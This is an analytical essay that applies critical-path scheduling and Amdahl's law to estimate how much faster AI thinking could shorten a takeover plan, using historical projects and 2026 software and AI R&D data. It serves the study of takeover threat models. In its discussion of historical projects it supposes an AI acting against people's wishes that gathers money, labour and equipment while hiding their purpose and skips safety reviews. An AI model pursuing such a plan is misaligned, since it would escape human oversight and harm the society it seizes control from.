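# Critical-path analysis of AI takeover plans: how much of the time faster thinking could save

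## How critical paths and Amdahl's law limit the gain from faster thinking

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, takes control of society's important decisions away from people and keeps it. Many arguments that this could happen quickly rely on the idea that a machine that reasons far faster than people could make and carry out its plans before anyone managed to respond. Critical-path analysis tests that idea using critical paths, from project management, and Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. The analyst breaks a plan into steps, works out which steps faster thinking would shorten, and calculates how soon the whole plan could finish.

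Suppose that choosing a spare part takes a person one day of reading, and delivery takes three more days. A buyer who thinks a hundred times faster finishes the reading in about a quarter of an hour but still waits three days for delivery, so the total falls only from four days to slightly more than three. A takeover plan would contain many more steps, and thinking might make up a far larger share of it, so this ratio does not apply, but the time saved can be calculated in the same way.

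### Steps, dependencies and the critical path

The reading in that example is a cognitive step, meaning that its duration depends on how fast the planner thinks. The delivery is a wall-clock step, whose duration depends on something else, such as chemistry, transport, a long computation or another person's reply. A month that a committee spends on a decision also counts as wall-clock time, even though the committee is thinking, because a faster planner doesn't make the committee decide sooner.

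A step depends on another when it cannot start until the other has finished. Steps that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so a plan usually takes less time than the sum of its steps. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, called the critical path, sets the shortest time in which the plan can finish. Steps off that path generally have slack, which is the time a step can be delayed without delaying the whole plan.

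Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe how to find this chain, using a method they had developed for the chemical company DuPont on early UNIVAC computers. The method makes two passes through a diagram of the plan. The forward pass finds the earliest time each junction in the diagram can be reached, which is when all the steps leading into it could be finished. The backward pass starts from the finish and finds the latest time each junction can be reached without delaying the end. A step is critical if the time between its earliest start and latest finish equals its duration. Any time left over is slack, which Kelley and Walker called "float".

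A critical-path diagram should include waiting as well as work. Kelley and Walker counted deliveries, and even the authorisation of funds, as jobs. Their first live test was a $10 million chemical plant project with 393 construction jobs and 156 deliveries and similar constraints. Only seven of the deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them in their own list of critical deliveries. About a tenth of the jobs were critical, and speeding up only those would have brought the finish forward by two months for about 1% more in direct cost. DuPont did not run the project on this experimental schedule, so the saving was calculated rather than observed. Still, experienced schedulers who had the plans misjudged which waits mattered, which is a reason to distrust a list of bottlenecks in a takeover plan if the writer compiled it by intuition.

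In the 1959 method, every job also has a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take no matter how much money or manpower a manager adds. As the manager compresses a project, more and more of its jobs become critical. Faster thinking lets the crash duration of every cognitive step fall towards zero but doesn't change the crash durations of the wall-clock steps.

### Amdahl's law and its inversion

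The second tool, Amdahl's law, comes from an argument about computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, doubted that linking many processors would make computers much faster. He estimated that 40% of the instructions in a typical production run were housekeeping, mostly moving data, and that this work had to happen in sequence. He argued that even if engineers cut the housekeeping by half or slightly more, it would still limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, no matter how many processors shared the rest of the work.

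Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but the one that now bears his name takes two lines to derive. Call the human-speed duration of a plan 1, measured along its critical path. Let p be the accelerable fraction, the share of that duration which faster thinking can shorten, and let s be the speed factor, the number of times faster than a human the AI completes cognitive steps. The thinking now takes p/s and the waiting still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

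speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the term p/s disappears and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

| Accelerable fraction p | Speedup at s = 10 | Speedup at s = 100 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If half of a plan's time is waiting, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people will finish it only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster. Near the bottom of the table, the speed factor matters much more, and so do small errors in p. Two analysts could agree that a plan is almost entirely thinking, but if one put p at 0.95 and the other at 0.99, their estimates of the maximum speedup would differ by a factor of five. Differences this small in p could account for much of the disagreement about fast takeovers.

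Published scenarios rarely state a value for p. They tend to state a duration, and the formula runs backwards just as well. If somebody claims that an AI would need only a fraction r of the time that human organisations would need (the human baseline), then r = (1 − p) + p/s, and rearranging gives

p = (1 − r) / (1 − 1/s)

The implied accelerable fraction is the value of p that the claim requires. Suppose a project would take people 100 weeks, and someone claims that an AI with s = 100 would finish it in five. Then r is 0.05 and p is about 0.96. The claim therefore requires that waiting take up no more than about four of the 100 weeks along the whole critical path, which one can check against the project's steps.

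If the claim had assumed s = 10, p would have been 1.06, which is impossible because thinking can't take up more than 100% of a plan's time. The inversion assumes that the AI follows the same plan as the humans, only faster. A value of p above 1 therefore means that the claim uses the wrong baseline, understates the speed factor, or involves a different plan.

### An 85-day plan worked through

Amdahl's law treats a plan as a single line of steps, but real plans branch. A small example shows how much difference that makes.

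| Step | Starts after | What sets its duration | Days at human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, design | nothing | thinking | 40 |
| B, delivery | A | transport | 10 |
| C, analysis | B | thinking | 30 |
| D, a decision by someone else | A | other people | 25 |
| E, assembly | C and D | physical work | 5 |

After the design, two chains run in parallel. Delivery and analysis together take 40 days, and the decision takes 25. Assembly has to wait for both, so it starts on day 80 and the plan finishes on day 85. The critical path is design, delivery, analysis and assembly (A, B, C and E), and the decision (D) has 15 days of slack.

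Of the 85 days on the critical path, 70 are thinking (A and C) and 15 are waiting (B and E). So p is 70/85, or 0.82, and Amdahl's law gives a minimum of 15 days and a maximum speedup of 5.7. If thinking were instantaneous, design and analysis would take no time and delivery would finish on day 10, but assembly couldn't start until the decision (D) arrived on day 25. With five days of assembly, the plan would take 30 days, twice the predicted minimum, because the critical path would now run through D, which was far from critical at human speed.

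The same thing happens at lower speeds. At s = 10, the design takes 4 days, delivery and analysis take 13, and the decision still takes 25, so the total is 4 + 25 + 5 = 34 days, compared with the 22 predicted by Amdahl's law.

The length of each chain as a function of s shows where the prediction fails. The chain through the delivery takes 15 + 70/s days, the chain through the decision takes 30 + 40/s days, and the plan takes as long as the longer of the two.

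| Speed factor | Amdahl's prediction (days) | Actual duration (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 22 | 34 |
| 100 | 15.7 | 30.4 |
| unlimited | 15 | 30 |

The two chains are equally long at s = 2. Amdahl's law is exact up to that point and overstates the time saved beyond it. Once the original critical path is shortened, another chain may become the longest, which can only make the plan finish later than Amdahl's figure. That figure is therefore the least time that a given plan could take.

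The accelerable fraction implied by a claimed duration is therefore also a minimum. If the plan finishes in 34 days instead of 85 at s = 10, the formula gives p = 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, but the true share on the original path is 0.82.

The example is also tidier than any real plan in how it labels its steps. Kelley and Walker noted that a planner can define a job narrowly or very broadly, from typing a report to all the work that leads up to it. A broad label hides waiting. If the 40 days of "design" include four days spent waiting for a supplier to answer questions, then the fastest possible finish is day 34 rather than day 30, and the diagram as drawn would never reveal it. Coarse diagrams of takeover plans probably overstate p for this reason. (Fixed durations flatter the plan too, since a step with several inputs waits for whichever comes last, and real steps vary.)

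### Span and Gustafson's objection

Computer scientists call the critical path of a computation its "span", meaning the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Even a machine with unlimited processors cannot finish in less time than the span takes. Copies of an AI are similar to processors. A thousand copies can read a thousand documents at once, and they can finish a design problem sooner if it splits into independent parts. Extra copies do not speed up reasoning in which each thought builds on the previous one.

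The best-known objection to Amdahl's law came from within parallel computing. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results for three physics simulations on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in these simulations was sequential. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on that machine, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

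He reached this result by letting the problem grow with the computer. People who get a bigger computer, he pointed out, seldom run the old problem on it. They run a finer simulation that takes about as long as the old one did. The sequential steps, such as loading the program, stay the same size while the parallel part grows. If a share q of the run time on a machine with N processors is sequential, a single processor would take q + (1 − q)N times as long on the same problem, which is close to N when q is small.

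Something similar can happen in the 85-day plan. At s = 10, the delivery arrives on day 14 and the decision comes on day 29. In those 15 days the AI can do 150 human-days of analysis instead of the planned 30 without delaying any step, so the assembly still finishes on day 34. Human planners would need 205 days for a plan with that much analysis, so someone could truthfully report a sixfold speedup, which is above the 5.7 ceiling for the original plan.

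Gustafson's point is correct, but it applies to how much an AI could accomplish in a fixed time, such as a month. Spare thinking capacity matters a lot there, and a plan with five times the analysis behind it may well be more likely to work. Amdahl's law, which holds the task fixed, is the right way to estimate how soon a given plan could be finished. Arguments about takeover are mistaken when they use the speedup calculated for a larger task to estimate how much sooner the original plan would finish.

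### Shortening a step, removing it, or choosing another plan

The analysis so far covers only a thinker that does the same things faster. A better thinker can also find that a step is unnecessary, and skipping that step can save more time than thinking faster.

In the example, suppose the planner finds a design that uses parts already at hand, so no delivery is needed. This saves 10 days at human speed but nothing at s = 10, because the plan still has to wait for the decision. If the planner instead finds a design that needs nobody's approval, removing the decision saves nothing at human speed, where it had 15 days of slack, but shortens the plan from 34 days to 22 at s = 10. The steps that a fast thinker most wants to remove may therefore be ones that human planners never thought of as obstacles, and an analyst who asks only what slows people down could miss them.

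Whether thinking can replace a particular wall-clock step, especially a physical experiment, depends on facts about that step that no formula can supply. If it can, the analyst can at least remove the step, keep the rest of the diagram, and recalculate.

The ceiling 1/(1 − p) applies only to the plan that p describes. If the planner drops the design and buys a finished device with a 12-day delivery, the new floor is 12 days and the old p is irrelevant. A goal such as "build the device" has no accelerable fraction until someone specifies a plan. This dependence on the plan is the most serious limitation of the approach, because a cleverer planner is more likely to know a shorter way.

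### What "thinking faster" means

The speed factor s in these formulas measures serial speed, which is how quickly one copy of the system gets through a chain of thoughts. People also use "thinks faster" for at least two other quantities, the number of copies and the quality of each thought. More copies help with work that can be divided. Better thoughts help mainly by removing steps and finding better plans, but they can also shorten a cognitive step by reaching the answer in fewer thoughts.

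In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay from his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner distinguishes the number of AI copies from the speed of each. He expects that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Within limits, a developer could trade copies for speed, running only a million copies but raising their speed from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times. Because experiments need computing power, which stays scarce, he expects a million times more research effort to yield something like ten times faster progress.

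The highest values of s come from comparing the clock speed of chips with the firing rate of synapses, which overstates how fast AI thinks. A modern chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, explains that one tick does not complete any useful piece of thinking. A large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, must take at least 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently, and a typical model needs about 200 in sequence to produce one token (a word or part of a word). That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users at once, but this does not make any single stream of thought faster.

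Output speeds have risen since then, but not by orders of magnitude for the strongest models. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares commercially available models, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79, both at their maximum reasoning settings, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 83. The fastest model in the table, Celeris-1, produced 1,663 tokens a second.

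How many times faster than a person a model is depends on the human activity used for comparison. A commenter on the clock-speed essay took 50 tokens as about 20 words and quick typing as about one word a second. By that conversion, the three leading models write 30 to 40 words a second, which makes them 30 to 40 times as fast as a typist. Researchers long put silent reading at about 300 words a minute and speech at 140 to 180, according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*. The same models are only six to eight times as fast as a person reading at 300 words a minute. Aschenbrenner's rough guess that people think at 100 tokens a minute would make the models around 50 times as fast. None of these is obviously the right comparison for planning, so a reasonable range for today's strongest models is from under ten to several tens of times human speed.

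Tokens per second is also an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index while using 27,000 output tokens per task against Fable's 78,000. Under Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the time for a task is the number of tokens used divided by output speed. At the October speeds (79 tokens a second for Astra and 65 for Fable), Astra would need a little under six minutes per task and Fable about 20. Astra would therefore finish a task about three and a half times as fast, although it generates tokens only about a fifth faster. Amdahl's formula should use the time taken to finish a cognitive step, not tokens per second.

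Speed also depends partly on how much someone will pay. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the trade-off between the speed of each request and the cost of each token. This trade-off depends on how many requests share the chips and how many chips serve one copy of the model. Commercial prices show the same trade-off. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price (Simon Willison, 2026). An AI with a large but fixed supply of chips would face a similar choice between running a few fast copies and many slow ones.

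Future hardware may raise s much further. In the same discussion of clock speeds, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that dedicated circuits could run a model about a million times faster than the brain, at enormous expense. The essay's author replied that signals could not cross such a large circuit fast enough, and they did not resolve the disagreement. But the engineer added that research and development would run into physical limits at much lower speeds, and Amdahl's law supports this point. For a plan with p = 0.95, raising s from 100 to a million increases the overall speedup only from 16.8 to 20.

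## Planning time and execution time in past projects and campaigns

Amdahl's formula requires a value for p, and past projects give a rough idea of how much of a large undertaking consists of thinking. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the Manhattan Project, the Allied invasion of Normandy and the 1991 Gulf War all have well-documented dates. Each divides roughly into planning (working out what to do), build-up (making or moving what the plan requires) and execution. Planning looks short in most of them, but dates alone don't show which steps held up the others. Finding that out means asking what each step depended on, as Kelley and Walker did with a chemical plant.

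### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese authorities released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American biotechnology company Moderna and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine, according to Moderna's announcement in Pipeline Review, *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*. Most of the later dates come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (2021), given by Moderna's president, and the start date of the main trial comes from a scientific review, *SARS-CoV-2*.

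| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January | Release of the viral sequence | |
| 13 January | Design settled | 2 |
| 7 February | First clinical batch complete | 25 |
| 16 March | First volunteer dosed | 38 |
| 27 July | Start of the main efficacy trial | 133 |
| 30 November | Announcement of 94% efficacy | 126 |
| 18 December | Emergency authorisation in the US | 18 |

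(Hoge told Congress that the first batch was ready 25 days after the release of the sequence. The dates fit only if the count starts two days later, with the finished design.)

Design took two of the 342 days, or 0.6%. If it had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, authorisation would have come two days earlier, on 16 December. Design also took only two of the 65 days to the first dose. Manufacture and quality testing took 42 days, and regulatory review and the start of the first trial took 21, according to a slide in Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020).

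The main trial took 126 days because the researchers had to wait for about 150 of its 30,000 participants to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives. Some participants had been given a placebo, and with fewer cases a difference between the groups might have been luck. How quickly cases accumulated depended on how many people were in the trial and how fast the virus was spreading around them, so more thought about the trial would not have produced more infections. Twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of infections in roughly half the time, once everyone had been through the dosing schedule. That schedule set a minimum of about six weeks, because the doses were four weeks apart and the main analysis counted only infections from two weeks after the second dose.

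The thinking in those 342 days also included writing trial protocols, analysing results and reviewing applications. If everything except the 42 days of manufacture and testing and the 126 days of the main trial counts as thinking, then thinking took 174 days, p is 0.51, and the ceiling on the speedup is 2.0. That count is far too generous, and the true ceiling must be lower, because the 133 days before the main trial included waiting to see how earlier volunteers' immune systems responded.

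The 0.6% figure may be too low to use as a general value for p, because it leaves out the work Moderna did before the project began. Moderna had spent ten years on its method of making vaccines and had worked on coronaviruses since 2015. It already knew which protein on the surface of the virus to target, and it had made more than 100 batches of similar material for human trials in the previous two years. The design took two days because most of the thinking was already done. But the true share is not necessarily high, because those ten years were largely spent on laboratory work and clinical trials, which also involved a great deal of waiting.

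Moderna also saved time without thinking any faster. It signed contracts with manufacturers in May and June, months before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and by the end of December it had delivered 17.8 million doses to the US government. Had it waited for the trial result before preparing its factories, most of that preparation would have moved onto the critical path. Starting early took money and a willingness to lose it. In early 2021 the bottleneck was filling vials, and Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial so that the same production line could deliver more vaccine. Dividing the calendar into "design" and "everything else" would miss this case, in which thinking shortened a wall-clock step.

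### Bomb design and bomb material

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had two main chains of work. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, produced the enriched uranium and plutonium for them. Most of the dates here come from the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010).

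| | Uranium bomb | Plutonium bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos begins work | March 1943 | March 1943 |
| Design fixed | February 1945 | March 1945 |
| Material | Enough for one bomb by about 1 August 1945 | First delivery 2 February 1945, in quantity from May |
| First explosion | 6 August 1945 | 16 July 1945 (test) |

Design took about two years, and plutonium production took about as long, from the opening of an army office near Hanford in February 1943 to the first delivery. The two ran side by side, so it matters which one held up the other.

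It is fairly clear that even an instantaneous design would have saved almost no time on the uranium bomb. The designers finished in February 1945, but the bomb wasn't ready until about the start of August, so the design had perhaps five months of slack. This was roughly the intention. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, describes the staff's task as finishing the design ahead of the scheduled deliveries of material. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy's Role in the Development and Employment of the Atomic Bomb* reports that an extra plant, which partly enriched uranium before the main plants took over, was credited with shortening the war by eight days. That credit makes sense only if the uranium supply determined when the bomb was ready.

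Design problems did hold up the plutonium bomb for a time. In July 1944, Los Alamos gave up its simplest design for the bomb after measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium contained too much of an unwanted isotope. In August, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, hoped to have a bomb of the alternative design in the second quarter of 1945. By the following April, he reported that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of one by late spring, though he still expected the uranium bomb about 1 August (Groves (1945), *Atomic Fission Bombs*). But plutonium arrived in quantity only from May, and the test took place on 16 July. Even a perfect design in 1943 could therefore have brought the test forward by about eleven weeks at most, out of a 28-month effort, and by less if enough plutonium for a bomb took a while to accumulate.

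The designers also needed the reactors, because the measurements that ruled out the simple design required reactor-made plutonium. A small reactor at Oak Ridge began operating in November 1943, and Los Alamos got samples from it the next spring. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the project, had warned of the problem beforehand, so a better planner might have moved people to the alternative sooner, but would have been acting on an untested warning.

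Building the factories also took thinking. In October 1942 Groves gave the project's Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design. They reached a compromise, but the final choice, on which everything at Hanford depended, came only in late February 1943, after nearly five months of arguments, engineering studies and measurements. A faster thinker could have shortened the arguments and studies, but not the time needed to build and run an experimental reactor.

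At Hanford, foresight may have saved more time than speed would have. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, its power began to fall after a few hours because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. DuPont, which built the reactor, had installed many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that it was being too cautious. Those tubes let the operators raise the power enough to overcome the problem, and the first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day. Radiation made repairs inside a working reactor largely impossible, so the delay could have been much longer without the extra tubes.

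By August 1945, both atomic bomb designs had been proven and production was the limiting step. Groves (1945) wrote to the Chief of Staff on 10 August that the next bomb would be ready after 17 or 18 August instead of after 24 August. He credited four days gained in manufacture and listed transport and weather as the remaining conditions.

### Two military campaigns

Operation Overlord was the Allied invasion of German-occupied France, and the Gulf War was a US-led coalition's campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

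| Phase | Overlord | Gulf War |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | April to July 1943 for the outline plan; detailed planning until the landing | From August 1990, during the build-up |
| Build-up | 15 July 1943 to 6 June 1944, 327 days | 7 August 1990 to 17 January 1991, 163 days |
| Execution | Landing to liberation of Paris, 6 June to 25 August 1944, 80 days | Air and ground war, 17 January to 28 February 1991, 42 days |

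British staffs had sketched cross-Channel operations since 1940, but the U.S. Navy's *Planning and Preparation for Cross-Channel (Overlord) Operations* (1946) dates formal detailed planning to early 1943, after the Allied leaders met at Casablanca. Lieutenant-General Frederick Morgan took charge of it that April and delivered an outline plan about three months later. In his covering letter, reproduced in TracesOfWar's *COSSAC plan voor operatie Overlord* (1943), Morgan explains that his orders already specified the forces available and a target date of 1 May 1944. Even if he had finished the plan immediately, that date would still have been more than a year away.

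The build-up also began before the outline plan. According to the naval despatch on the landings printed in The Gazette, a skeleton staff had been doing administrative planning in Britain since May 1942, and preparations were far advanced before the operational plan took shape. The 327 days in the table therefore cover only the part of the build-up that followed the outline plan.

Early in 1944 the Allied commanders enlarged the Normandy assault from three divisions to five. This required more landing craft, so they postponed the operation by about a month to let more of them arrive. *Report No. 42*, a Canadian Army history, lists suitable landing craft among the essential problems of any Channel crossing and says that the difficulty of predicting the weather governed Eisenhower's final decision. An AI planner might have seen in April 1943 that five divisions were better than three. That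 could have saved the month if shipyards had received the order earlier, but it would have saved no time if they were already working as fast as they could.

The timeline ends 80 days after the landing partly because of a decision, as well as the time spent marching and fighting. Eisenhower at first intended to bypass Paris, but changed his mind in August after an uprising broke out in the city.

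In the Gulf War, Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and the first American forces began deploying five days later. The air campaign began on 17 January, 38 days before the ground offensive, which began on 24 February and lasted about 100 hours. The build-up before the air campaign took 80% of the 205 days between the first deployment and the ceasefire, and ground fighting took about 2%.

Those percentages have no separate row for planning, because it went on while ships and aircraft were moving troops. Yet planning may have affected the end date more than it did in Overlord. The ground plan that American staff presented in October used one army corps, and commanders judged it too risky. They preferred a plan that went wide around the Iraqi defences, which needed a second corps from Germany. President George H. W. Bush announced that deployment on 8 November, and the corps was still arriving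 when the air war began. If someone had produced the preferred plan in August and got it approved, those forces could have started moving up to three months earlier. But such early approval is doubtful, because the coalition's political case took time to assemble. The United Nations Security Council authorised force only on 29 November, and it gave Iraq a deadline of 15 January. That deadline would soon have limited the time that faster planning could save.

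### What Flyvbjerg's data measure

Four famous cases are a small sample, and all of them went well. The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled much larger datasets, mostly of projects that did not go well. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) covers 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, nine in ten of which cost more than forecast. For the 111 projects with data on timing, the time from the decision to build until opening averaged 6.6 years for bridges and tunnels, 6.3 for railways and 4.3 for roads.

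Longer projects also overran their budgets by more. Among the 101 projects that took less than 13 years, each additional year was associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a separate analysis of 78 Dutch projects, also found this relation, at 3.74 points a year.

Those six years are counted from the decision to build, so they leave out the planning that led up to that decision and include any design work that followed it. They therefore can't be treated as execution time and compared with the earlier planning. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) splits the period into a pre-construction phase and a construction phase, but pre-construction can involve permits and land purchases as well as design. Neither phase is purely cognitive or purely wall-clock, so p can't be estimated from either.

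Flyvbjerg advises project planners to "Think Slow, Act Fast", the subtitle of Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2021) in *Infrastructure*. In BCG Henderson Institute's *How Big Things Get Done with Bent Flyvbjerg*, he argues that a longer project is exposed to more risk, including rare disasters, so people should think carefully before they start and then deliver quickly. Careful planning delays the start of a human project, but an AI with a high speed factor could do years' worth of it in weeks. Most of the AI's advantage might then come from fewer mistakes and less rework during delivery. If so, the share of time that past projects spent on planning understates how much time better planning could save.

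The advice is plausible, but these regressions don't measure how much it could save. In the 2004 data, project length explains only about 12% of the variation in cost overruns, and the study did not test whether more planning made delivery shorter. Bad ground or a political dispute tends to make a project both late and expensive, and in such cases the lateness doesn't cause all of the expense. In the Dutch data, total length had a statistically significant relation to cost overruns, but delay did not.

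### From calendar shares to an AI's plan

Overlord shows that planning's share of the calendar can be a very poor estimate of p. Morgan's three months were a little under a fifth of the time from his appointment to the liberation of Paris. Using that share as p would give a maximum speedup of about 1.2, but finishing the outline plan instantly would have saved no time, because other factors set the invasion date. In the Gulf War the calendar share was zero, but better planning might have saved weeks or months. The errors go in opposite directions, so there is no standard correction, and estimating p requires drawing the dependencies.

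Even after the dependencies are drawn, whether some steps count as wall-clock steps depends on who is planning. The Allies appointed a supreme commander for Overlord only in December 1943, about eight months after Morgan started work. For Morgan, that was a wall-clock step. A single AI system directing an operation would have no commander to appoint and few allies to consult, and it might make in minutes choices that took human coalitions months. It might also speed up many decisions during a build-up or campaign, such as which supplier to use or how to respond to a setback. Counting everything after the plan as fixed would therefore make p too low. New methods can also shorten physical work, as better sequencing technology did during the Human Genome Project.

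Even so, the minimum time for the physical steps in these cases was long. Soldiers had to cross oceans, reactors had to run for weeks before anyone could extract plutonium, and volunteers had to catch a virus. We can't tell from these cases whether a different approach would have avoided those waits.

Choosing cases from successful projects makes that problem worse. People remember the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb. A project in which nobody could think of a workable approach would never have reached a build-up, so it would not appear in a list of great mobilisations, even though thinking was its bottleneck throughout. A sample of successes therefore probably understates how often better thinking would have changed the outcome. It also leaves out campaigns that stalled and projects that ran years late, which makes execution look quicker and more reliable than it usually is.

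These organisers also had help. The army needed half a million acres around Hanford, and when many landowners rejected its first offers and went to court over the price, the officer in charge settled with them to save time. At Oak Ridge, about 3,000 people left their homes within weeks. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month. Moderna had tens of thousands of volunteers, US government commitments of up to about $955 million for developing its vaccine, and a separate contract for the doses. The coalition against Iraq spent more than five months openly assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia, with the Saudis' permission, and Iraq did not launch a major attack on them.

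An AI acting against people's wishes could not count on any of this. It would have to acquire money, labour and equipment by other means, probably while hiding their purpose, and each of these extra steps may involve waiting for people. But it would not need a Security Council resolution or a safety review, so it could avoid some of the waits in these timelines. It could not skip all of them, because planners also use trials and test explosions to learn whether something works. An AI that already ran part of a company or an army with its owners' approval would start with some of the authority that Groves had, and would need fewer of the extra steps.

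## Software development and AI research in 2026

Many arguments about AI takeover begin with an AI that improves itself, or that takes over the research of the company that built it, and so becomes far more capable before anyone can react. There is better evidence about this first stage than about most later ones, because programmers and AI researchers already work with systems that write code much faster than they can, while people still review the code, decide what to release and wait for experiments to finish. The vaccine and bomb projects had no fast thinker, so any value of p for them is a guess about what one would have changed.

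### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They linked the developers' activity to records of their AI tool use, and compared those who took up a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) by 40%. The cumulative effect rose to 140% with agents that work interactively with a programmer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own.

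The effect on finished software was much smaller. The same developers produced 50% more projects but only 30% more releases (versions published for people to use), according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

These figures can go into the inverted form of Amdahl's law. If coding is the step that got faster, s is 2.8. If releases measure the whole job, the overall speedup is 1.3, so the job takes 1/1.3, or 77%, of its former time. That gives p = 0.23/0.64, or about 0.36. Under these assumptions, coding used to take a little over a third of the time needed to release software, and instant coding would raise releases by at most 56%.

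The result depends heavily on which measures go in. Quartz (2026) reports from the same study that the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. (The lower figure for releases may reflect a narrower set of tools.)

| Measure of the faster step | Measure of the whole job | Implied p | Maximum speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits, 2.8 times | Projects, 1.5 times | 0.52 | 2.1 |
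| Commits, 2.8 times | Releases, 1.3 times | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Lines of code, 8.4 times | Releases, 1.2 times | 0.19 | 1.2 |

A more serious problem with all three rows is that they use rates of output, while Amdahl's law is about durations. Suppose a programmer needs one day to write a change and a colleague needs two days to review it. If an AI tool cuts the writing to a tenth of a day, each change takes 2.1 days instead of three, a reduction of only 30%. But if the programmer starts each new change while earlier ones are in review, and there are enough reviewers, output rises tenfold, from one change a day to ten.

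The error can also go the other way. Developers in the study made about twice as many commits per release as before (2.8/1.3). Some of that extra code may be waste, but if the releases got bigger or better, a release like the earlier ones would now take less time than the figures suggest. So 0.36 is only a rough sign that a large part of releasing software is something other than writing code, and p could be higher or lower.

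*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a single company, comes closer to measuring durations. The company had ordered its engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before merging them into the product. The study reports that the average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3 times, so new staff don't explain the rise.

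Each change spent at least as long in review as before, even though the company was merging twice as many. Average review time rose by roughly 12% when a developer adopted AI. It didn't change significantly after the company's order, but the number of review comments rose by about 40%. The order may also have inflated the number of merged pull requests, since an engineer with a quota has a reason to split one change into two. The estimated effect of adopting AI shrinks when adopters are compared only with developers who hadn't adopted it yet, and one of the two methods that make this comparison finds no statistically significant effect.

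### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures about their own work that sound much more dramatic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

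The 80% figure is very weak evidence about speed. If a team's programmers write as much code as they did last year and AI tools add four times that amount, AI writes 80% of the code without taking over any of the old work. The percentage would be the same whether or not the extra code was valuable. Even if AI did replace 80% of the old coding, researchers would still have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

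The 26% figure is closer to an accelerable fraction because Anthropic weighted it by time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. If the automated 26% took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

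That number could be too low, because AI also helps with the other 74%. But weights based on staff time would tend to make p too high, because a training run can hold up a project for months while taking little staff time. Anthropic published only the overall shares, so nobody outside the company can recalculate p along a critical path.

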